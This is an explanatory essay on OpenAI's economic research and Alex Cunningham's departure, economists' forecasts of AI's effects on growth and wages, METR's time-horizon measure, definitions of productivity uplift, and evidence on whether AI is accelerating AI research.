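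OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026) presents the latest figures as a shift from answers to action. Its main evidence is that people are more than twice as likely to use ChatGPT for doing at work as outside it. This compares two settings rather than two dates, so it doesn't establish a shift, and the 2025 paper already contained a similar gap. If about a third of that paper's sampled messages concerned work, its figures imply that doing made up 56% of messages at work and 32% elsewhere, a ratio of about 1.75. Outside work, asking is still the largest category. A shift toward doing may well be under way, though, especially in the products that Signals leaves out.

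Other researchers have applied the same categories to their own data from users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Their study, also called *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), likewise found that work conversations were disproportionately in the "Doing" category. This supports the distinction between work and personal use, but the study provides no more evidence about productivity than the original.

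### The departure

Cunningham left OpenAI in September 2025, the month the paper came out. Soon afterwards, he wrote in an essay on the economics of AI that he would explain his reasons "another time".

On December 9, WIRED published a report citing four anonymous sources. They said that OpenAI had become more guarded about publishing research on how AI could harm the economy, and that this had contributed to the departure of at least two members of the economic research team, including Cunningham. They also said he had written in a parting message to colleagues that the team faced a tension between rigorous analysis and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. Cunningham declined to comment to WIRED.

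After Cunningham left, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, responded to the concerns in an internal message. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) reproduces part of it. Kwon wrote that his view on hard subjects "is not that we shouldn't talk about them". He argued that OpenAI is more than a research institution, and that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world.

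The published passage could mean that researchers who find a problem should also help the company solve it, which is a reasonable request. It could also mean that researchers can't publish bad news until the company has a solution, which would delay the findings outsiders most need.

An OpenAI spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said publicly that the company had expanded the scope of its economic research since hiring Chatterji, and that the team's "rigorous analysis" covered possible disruptions as well as benefits. Friedlander conceded nothing, but he did not really answer the allegation either, because a team can grow and publish more while its managers become more cautious about certain topics.

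WIRED had seen Kwon's message and could quote it, but it relied on sources for the contents of Cunningham's message, including the phrase about advocacy, and those sources may have shared his frustration. Four people's consistent accounts are still meaningful evidence, particularly about the mood of a small team, but they are much weaker evidence about why any particular paper did or did not appear. None of the accounts identifies a study that OpenAI suppressed, a result that it ordered someone to change, or the person who gave such an order.

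Several outlets went further than this. Frank Landymore wrote in Futurism that OpenAI was making it hard for researchers to publish work "that tells the truth", and paraphrased the remark about advocacy as one about propaganda. CleanTechnica's headline, *OpenAI Pushing Propaganda Over Research, Researchers Who Quit Argue* (2025), attributed the propaganda claim to the researchers themselves. eWeek reported in its headline that Cunningham had accused the company of silencing research, an accusation he has not made in public.

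Brundage, speaking under his own name, wrote when he resigned in 2024 that OpenAI's limits on what he could publish had become too restrictive. He had helped write the company's publication policies, and he thought some constraints were reasonable in industry. His account is good evidence that publication review caused friction before Chatterji took over the economists, but it doesn't show what happened to economic research a year later.

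Zoë Hitzig, who co-wrote the usage study, resigned in February 2026. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI researcher quits over slippery slope of ChatGPT ads* (2026), she objected to OpenAI introducing advertisements in ChatGPT and feared that the company was losing interest in the larger problems AI poses for society. Her complaint also concerns commercial pressure, but it is a different complaint and does not confirm the WIRED report.

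Cunningham does not seem to have published the explanation he promised. His résumé and METR's biography list his economic work at OpenAI but not his reason for leaving. If he or someone else released his parting message, it would show what he thought at the time.

### What OpenAI published on jobs in 2026

In April 2026, seven months after Cunningham left, OpenAI's economists published a study of the jobs at risk from AI. Its main finding, according to Morningstar, is that 18% of US jobs face a relatively higher risk in the near term. Alex Martin Richmond, the labor economist who wrote the study, starts from a job's exposure, meaning how many of its tasks AI could perform. Chatterji argued in the introduction that exposure alone is "too blunt a measure" to predict disruption.

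One reason is that cheaper output can raise demand. Suppose AI lets a programmer write twice as much software, and the price of software falls by half. If customers then buy three times as much, companies need 50% more programmers. If they buy only 20% more, companies need 40% fewer. National Review's *A More Nuanced Analysis of AI's Effect on Jobs* contrasts software engineers with chief executives, since a company needs only one chief executive, however cheap their work becomes.

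Current use is also well below what is technically possible. Axios' *New AI jobs risk paper posits less doom and gloom* (2026) reports that workers in the most vulnerable jobs, such as bookkeepers and data-entry clerks, use AI for three times as many of their relevant tasks as less exposed workers do. They still use it for only a fraction of the tasks it could handle. This may be reassuring, or it could mean that most of the effect is still to come. OpenAI's *The AI jobs transition framework* warns against both overstating immediate disruption and understating the long-run impact. It also describes the transition as something the company can "shape, not simply observe", which is close to Kwon's position.

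OpenAI had also published earlier results that bear on job losses. Carnegie Endowment (2026) describes GDPval, a test of AI on 1,320 tasks from 44 occupations, which the company's economists chose for their importance to the US economy. People who expect AI to replace white-collar workers cite such tests. OpenAI therefore does publish some uncomfortable results. The WIRED report claimed only that the company had become more guarded, and one study with a fairly mild conclusion neither confirms nor refutes that. Nobody outside the company knows what else the economists wanted to study.

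### Research on a company's own product

The best argument for research inside companies is that they have the data. An outside economist could not have drawn a random sample of all ChatGPT conversations. *How people use ChatGPT, for work and not* (2025), a post on an economics blog, notes the authors' privileged access and their detailed precautions to protect privacy. Outsiders can use public collections such as WildChat, or conversations that volunteers donate, but the people who share their chats may not be typical. Research on feed ranking had the same difficulty, since it relied on leaked Facebook documents.

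A company can bias the published evidence without falsifying any results. Suppose its economists run five sound studies of how AI affects employment in different industries, and find changes of −2%, −1%, 0%, 1% and 2%. The average is zero. If the company publishes only the three studies that found no losses, readers will see an average gain of 1%. Managers can produce the same bias earlier and less visibly by approving some research questions and discouraging others.

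The usage paper is a descriptive study, and its abstract makes modest claims. In the accompanying announcement, however, OpenAI said that the growth in use underscored its belief that access to AI "should be treated as a basic right". A count of messages is not evidence for or against a right. The promotional statement does not make the paper wrong, but it does attach advocacy to research. Because it is public, it is firmer evidence of the tension that Cunningham reportedly described than any of the anonymous accounts.

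The authors took some precautions against bias by working with a Harvard co-author and offering their code on request, although outsiders could not rerun it on the original messages. Chatterji and colleagues thank Kwon for help or comments. Many companies have executives read research before publication, and there is no sign that he changed anything, but readers can't tell what his role was. Signals is another partial safeguard because a company that publishes the same statistics every quarter can't easily hide unfavorable results, though it still decides which statistics to include.

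Stronger safeguards would give outsiders some control over a company's research. The company could let academics choose the questions and guarantee in advance that they may publish the answers, subject to review only for privacy and trade secrets. It could also register its planned studies publicly, so that readers would notice if one never appeared. Either step would have made the dispute about OpenAI's economists much easier to resolve.

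Alarming results can serve an AI company's interests as well as optimistic ones can. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, has repeatedly warned that AI could automate much white-collar work. David Sacks, a White House adviser, accused Anthropic of using fear to win favourable regulation. Brundage, who had worked at OpenAI, wrote that people often dismiss warnings from industry as hype. When he left, OpenAI offered him funding, computing credits and early access to its models for his new work. He hesitated to accept because the help "may compromise the reality and/or perception of independence".

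## Forecasting and measuring AI's economic effects (2025–2026)

In September 2025, the month he left OpenAI, Cunningham published *Economics and Transformative AI*, an essay criticizing how economists forecast AI's effect on growth. He argued that the leading forecasts cover the diffusion of existing AI to more users and uses, and assume that AI itself stops improving. He repeated this criticism in October in notes from the Curve conference, where he also complained that hardly anyone had forecast what much stronger AI would do to wages, land prices or incomes.

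### Forecasts that hold AI still

In *The Curve & Economic Impacts of AI*, Cunningham (2025) names two forecasts in particular. Daron Acemoglu of MIT expected AI to add about 0.06% a year to growth, and Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel expected about 1%. Acemoglu estimated that within ten years companies would profitably use AI for about 4.6% of the economy's work, cutting the cost of that work by about 14%. Multiplying the two gives a gain of 0.66% over the decade. Better models would raise both numbers, and doubling each would quadruple the gain.

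Cunningham guessed that about half of a year's growth in AI use came from better models. Suppose, for illustration, that use quadruples every year, with diffusion and better models each doubling it. After three years, use would have grown 64-fold, but a forecaster who counted only diffusion would have expected 8-fold growth. The ChatGPT usage data can't confirm the guess, because people send more messages both when the model improves and when they discover new uses for it.

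The forecasters can reasonably argue that they can check measured savings from existing tools, while including future models would require guessing what those models will do. Acemoglu also expected later gains to be harder to get, because the early experiments covered tasks with clear right answers, and much of the remaining work depends on context and has no obvious measure of success. Models have improved greatly since he wrote, so a forecast that assumes they stay the same is out of date about the technology. It may still be closer on GDP than its critics expected, since growth was still modest in May 2026, according to Cunningham.

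In October 2025 Cunningham knew of only two concrete economic forecasts that allowed for AI that could do all human work. Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh projected that GDP would triple over 15 years, growing nearly 8% a year. GATE, a model from the research group Epoch AI, projected full automation in 2034, by which time world output would have grown tenfold. In both forecasts, wages rise at first and later collapse.

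Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus expected rapid progress in AI but little change in economic variables. Cunningham pointed out that these smooth forecasts could hide disagreement, or uncertainty about when strong AI will arrive. Investors didn't seem to expect an upheaval either. People who think they will soon be much richer have less reason to save, which should push up real interest rates, but that hadn't happened. Cunningham proposed paying a couple of dozen economics students to write explicit five-page forecasts, with prizes for the best.

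### What GDP leaves out

Even a correct GDP forecast could miss much of AI's benefit, because GDP mostly counts things people pay for. In Cunningham's example, someone fixes a garage door with ChatGPT's help instead of calling a repairer. The owner gets the same working door, but the repair is no longer counted in GDP. If the repairer would have charged $300 and the owner needs only a $20 part, the owner is $280 better off, less the value of the time spent.

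Total GDP doesn't have to fall, since the owner can spend the $280 on something else and the repairer can take another job. The statistics would then include the other job but not the repair. Statisticians have always left out unpaid work at home, such as cooking, but people use ChatGPT so much outside work that AI could make the omission much larger. The example isn't enough to estimate its size, but economists could get a rough figure by asking users how much money they would accept to give up the chatbot for a month.

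### Wages when computers can do the work

Many economists expect AI to raise wages, as earlier machines did by making each worker more productive. Cunningham's reply is a small model in which computers do the same work as people, and both need land:

Y = (N^ρ + (L + C)^ρ)^(1/ρ)

Y is output, N is land (including other natural resources), L is labour and C is computers. The lower the parameter ρ, the harder it is for work to make up for a shortage of land. When ρ = −1, the formula becomes Y = 1 / (1/N + 1/(L + C)). The wage is what one more worker would add to output, which is (Y / (L + C))².

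Start with 100 units each of land and labour, and add computers:

| Computers | Output | Wage | Income of land | Income of workers | Income of computers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 0.25 | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| 100 | 67 | 0.11 | 44 | 11 | 11 |
| 900 | 91 | 0.008 | 83 | 0.8 | 7.4 |

In the model, output nearly doubles and the wage falls by 97%. Landowners receive almost all of the output, because land is the only thing still scarce. The model measures the wage in goods, so the 97% fall already accounts for goods becoming cheaper.

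The wage falls for any value of ρ below 1, though with ρ = 0.5 it falls only from 2 to about 1.3 and can never drop below 1. The result depends much more on computers being perfect substitutes for people than on the exact value of ρ. If people instead do something essential that computers can't, labour takes land's place in the formula and computers are the only other input. Raising the number of computers from 100 to 900 then lifts the wage from 0.25 to 0.81. Economists who expect wages to rise usually have an economy like this in mind. The two views are compatible if the economy passes from one state to the other, which is roughly what happens in GATE and in Korinek and Suh's forecast.

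The model also fixes the amount of land. If AI made each acre ten times as productive while computers multiplied the workforce by ten, the wage would stay at 0.25. Even with land fixed, a collapse in wages would not necessarily make workers poor, because total output per person rises from 0.5 to 0.91. Workers who owned the land, or received a share of its rent through taxes, could be better off than before.

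### Time horizon

Cunningham complained that people discuss "strong AI" or "AGI" without a standard definition. He thought the best concrete measure of AI's capabilities was probably time horizon, which METR had introduced before he joined. Forecasters can use it to ask specific questions, such as what happens to employment when AI can do a task that takes a person a month.

Staff at METR measure how long skilled people take to complete a set of tasks, mostly in software and research, and run AI models on the same tasks. They then fit a curve showing how a model's success rate falls as the tasks take people longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A model with a five-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person five hours, though it usually finishes much faster.

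Thomas Kwa, one of the original paper's main authors, described its limits in a January 2026 note for METR. The horizon estimate for Claude Opus 4.5, then a leading model, was 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that required using a computer by sight. The test tasks are also tidier than most real work and need less background knowledge. Kwa was more confident in the long-run trend, a doubling every six to seven months, because the tasks range in length by a factor of about 10,000, so moderate errors hardly change the slope. But he credited Cunningham with pointing out that human times for most of the longest tasks are only estimates, so a consistent error in them could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025.

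In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares extrapolations of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google reported about their internal use of AI. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times as long as Google's. Naam is partly criticizing how other people use the chart, since these extrapolations infer a model's horizon from its score on a general capability index. Kwa had already warned in a note that benchmark tasks differ from real ones, but most readers of the chart would have allowed for a gap much smaller than a factor of 33.

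If the gap stayed at this size, real work would trail the chart by about 20 months, since multiplying a horizon by 33 takes about five doublings and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a pace of one doubling every four months. Naam argues that the gap is growing, which would be a much more serious problem because it would cast doubt on the slope, the part of the result that METR defends most firmly.

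METR's update the day before had moved toward messier work. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes models that are getting harder to measure as they improve. The new tests included much longer tasks and some that require judgment. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results give some support to Acemoglu's expectation about hard tasks from two years earlier, even though many models have been released since.

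### Three kinds of uplift

Ability on a test still has to turn into productivity. Uplift is the factor by which AI raises a person's productivity, and in May 2026 Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, showed that the word covers three different quantities. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI lets people do the work they did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much longer their present work would take without AI. Uplift in value, the one that matters for the economy, is how much more they accomplish. Under some simplifying assumptions,

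uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Suppose an engineer spends an eight-hour day writing four documents and four pull requests (proposed changes to a program), each of which takes an hour. AI then halves the time for a pull request, and the engineer switches to four documents and eight pull requests.

With AI, the old work would take six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 33%. The new work would have taken twelve hours without AI instead of eight, an uplift of 50%. If the value of a day is the square root of the number of documents times the number of pull requests, AI raises it from 4 to 5.66, an uplift of 41%.

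The ordering holds because people choose their tasks sensibly. With AI, the engineer could have kept the old mix and done a third more of everything, for a value of 5.33, but chose a different mix, which must be worth at least that much. Before AI, the engineer could have done two-thirds of the new mix in eight hours, for a value of 3.77, but preferred the old mix, which was worth 4. The gain in value therefore can't exceed 50%. Economists use the same reasoning to place the true rise in the cost of living between two price indices, one based on what people used to buy and one on what they buy now.

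The three measures differ more as AI's effect becomes more uneven. If a pull request took five hours before AI and one hour after, the measures would be 67%, 124% and 200%.

Cunningham and Whitfill give the name "Cadillac tasks" to work that people take on only because AI has made it easy. One of them (Whitfill, according to Windfall Trust's *Brief #11*) began building personal apps once a coding agent could produce a working one in a single attempt. Something that would have taken months now took minutes, which feels like a huge gain in productivity. But he hadn't built the apps when earlier AI tools had already reduced the effort considerably, so they were worth less to him than even that reduced effort. Cunningham and Whitfill suggest that such tasks help explain why workers report being two to ten times as productive while GDP growth remains modest.

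They also questioned an estimate by Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory of Anthropic that the Claude chatbot could raise productivity by about 17%. Tamkin and McCrory found that people regularly used Claude for tasks making up about 11% of the economy's work, weighted by wages, and estimated that it cut the time these tasks took by 80%, a fivefold speedup. Under Hulten's theorem, a standard approximation, the productivity gain is the share of work multiplied by the natural logarithm of the speedup: 0.11 × ln 5 ≈ 0.17.

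Cunningham and Whitfill think the 11% is probably too high, although its reliance on the mix of tasks before AI might suggest it is too low. People bring Claude the parts of a task where it helps most, so a fivefold speedup on those parts is weak evidence about the rest. If the speedup applied to only a fifth of the work in each category, an invented share, the same formula would give about 3.5%. Windfall Trust finds this argument unconvincing for Cunningham and Whitfill's examples, translation and memo writing, because chatbots can do such work from start to finish and the task categories are already narrow. Finding the real share would require records of everything people do in a day, including the work they never show to Claude.

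The philosopher Toby Ord objected to the assumptions about how people value their work. Cunningham and Whitfill acknowledged that they had simplified, but replied that their main conclusion holds under broader assumptions. The result depends most on the assumption that doing twice as much of everything is worth exactly twice as much. If extra output is instead worth less and less, so that the value of the engineer's day is the fourth root of documents times pull requests, value rises by only 19%, which is below the supposed minimum of 33%.

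The ordering holds again if uplift in value is measured by how much longer the engineer would need to reach the same value without AI. That uplift is still 41%, because taking a different root doesn't change which combinations of work the engineer prefers. Ord's objection therefore limits what the result implies about profits or happiness, but it weakens claims about time much less.

### AI that speeds up AI research

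Uplift has the largest consequences in AI research, where better models could help build even better ones, a process called recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 Whitfill and Cunningham published a note in METR's *Notes* on whether this feedback could be strong enough to keep research accelerating without further outside help. As in the apple-picking model, the answer depends on the size of each gain relative to the last. If a 10% improvement produces a further 8%, then 6.4%, and so on, the gains shrink toward zero, but if it produces 11%, then 12.1%, they keep growing.

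The companies' internal productivity figures are hard to interpret, for the reasons already given. Anthropic said its staff were merging eight times as much code a day as before AI. In the engineer's example, eight times as many pull requests with the same number of documents would multiply value by about 2.8, and by much less if most of the extra code went to Cadillac tasks.

METR looked at the results of the research instead. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR estimated that Anthropic's models had improved about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably caused most of the difference. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026),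 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most useful.

OpenAI then published the pretraining loss of 13 models on a fixed sample of its own code. Pretraining is the imitation-learning stage, and the loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. Cunningham and two METR colleagues, Cotra and Denain, analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast. On the usual logarithmic scale, this means the probability a model gave to the correct next piece of text rose by about 2% a year before the change and by about 17% a year after it.

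AI-assisted research could have caused the break, but so could a backlog of research. A LessWrong commenter, gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, points out that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and that its president, Greg Brockman, described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research arriving at once. The fitted lines fall by an average of roughly 0.06 a year from early 2024 to November 2026, less than three times the old rate. Allowing for a backlog makes the jump look much smaller, and ordinary human research might account for what remains.

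The measurements may also be flawed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports Ord's worry that the shape of the curve is an artifact, and notes that OpenAI's test sample is small. He also says the figures may not correct for a change that began with GPT-4o, when the models started dividing text into longer pieces, which are harder to predict. That change came in 2024, too early to cause a break in 2026, but it could have hidden some of the earlier progress and made the old slope look too flat.

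Loss measures only part of a model's ability because it leaves out the effects of reinforcement learning, a later stage that includes training on checked outcomes. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index. Conversely, two such indices show no break in 2026 to match the one in loss. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR researchers' tentative explanation for this mismatch, which is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

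Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, answered OpenAI by publishing his own company's curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), which also shows loss falling over time. Curves from more companies would help to separate OpenAI's backlog from a general acceleration, especially if the companies tested their models on the same large body of new text and reported loss per character, to remove the effect of how each model divides text. They would also need to say how much computing power each model used, since more computing power lowers loss without any new ideas. Even then, only a record of which improvements came from people and which from AI could show whether AI had caused the change. The backlog explanation can be tested without confidential data, because it predicts that OpenAI's loss should start falling more slowly again once the company has used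 up its two years of stored research.
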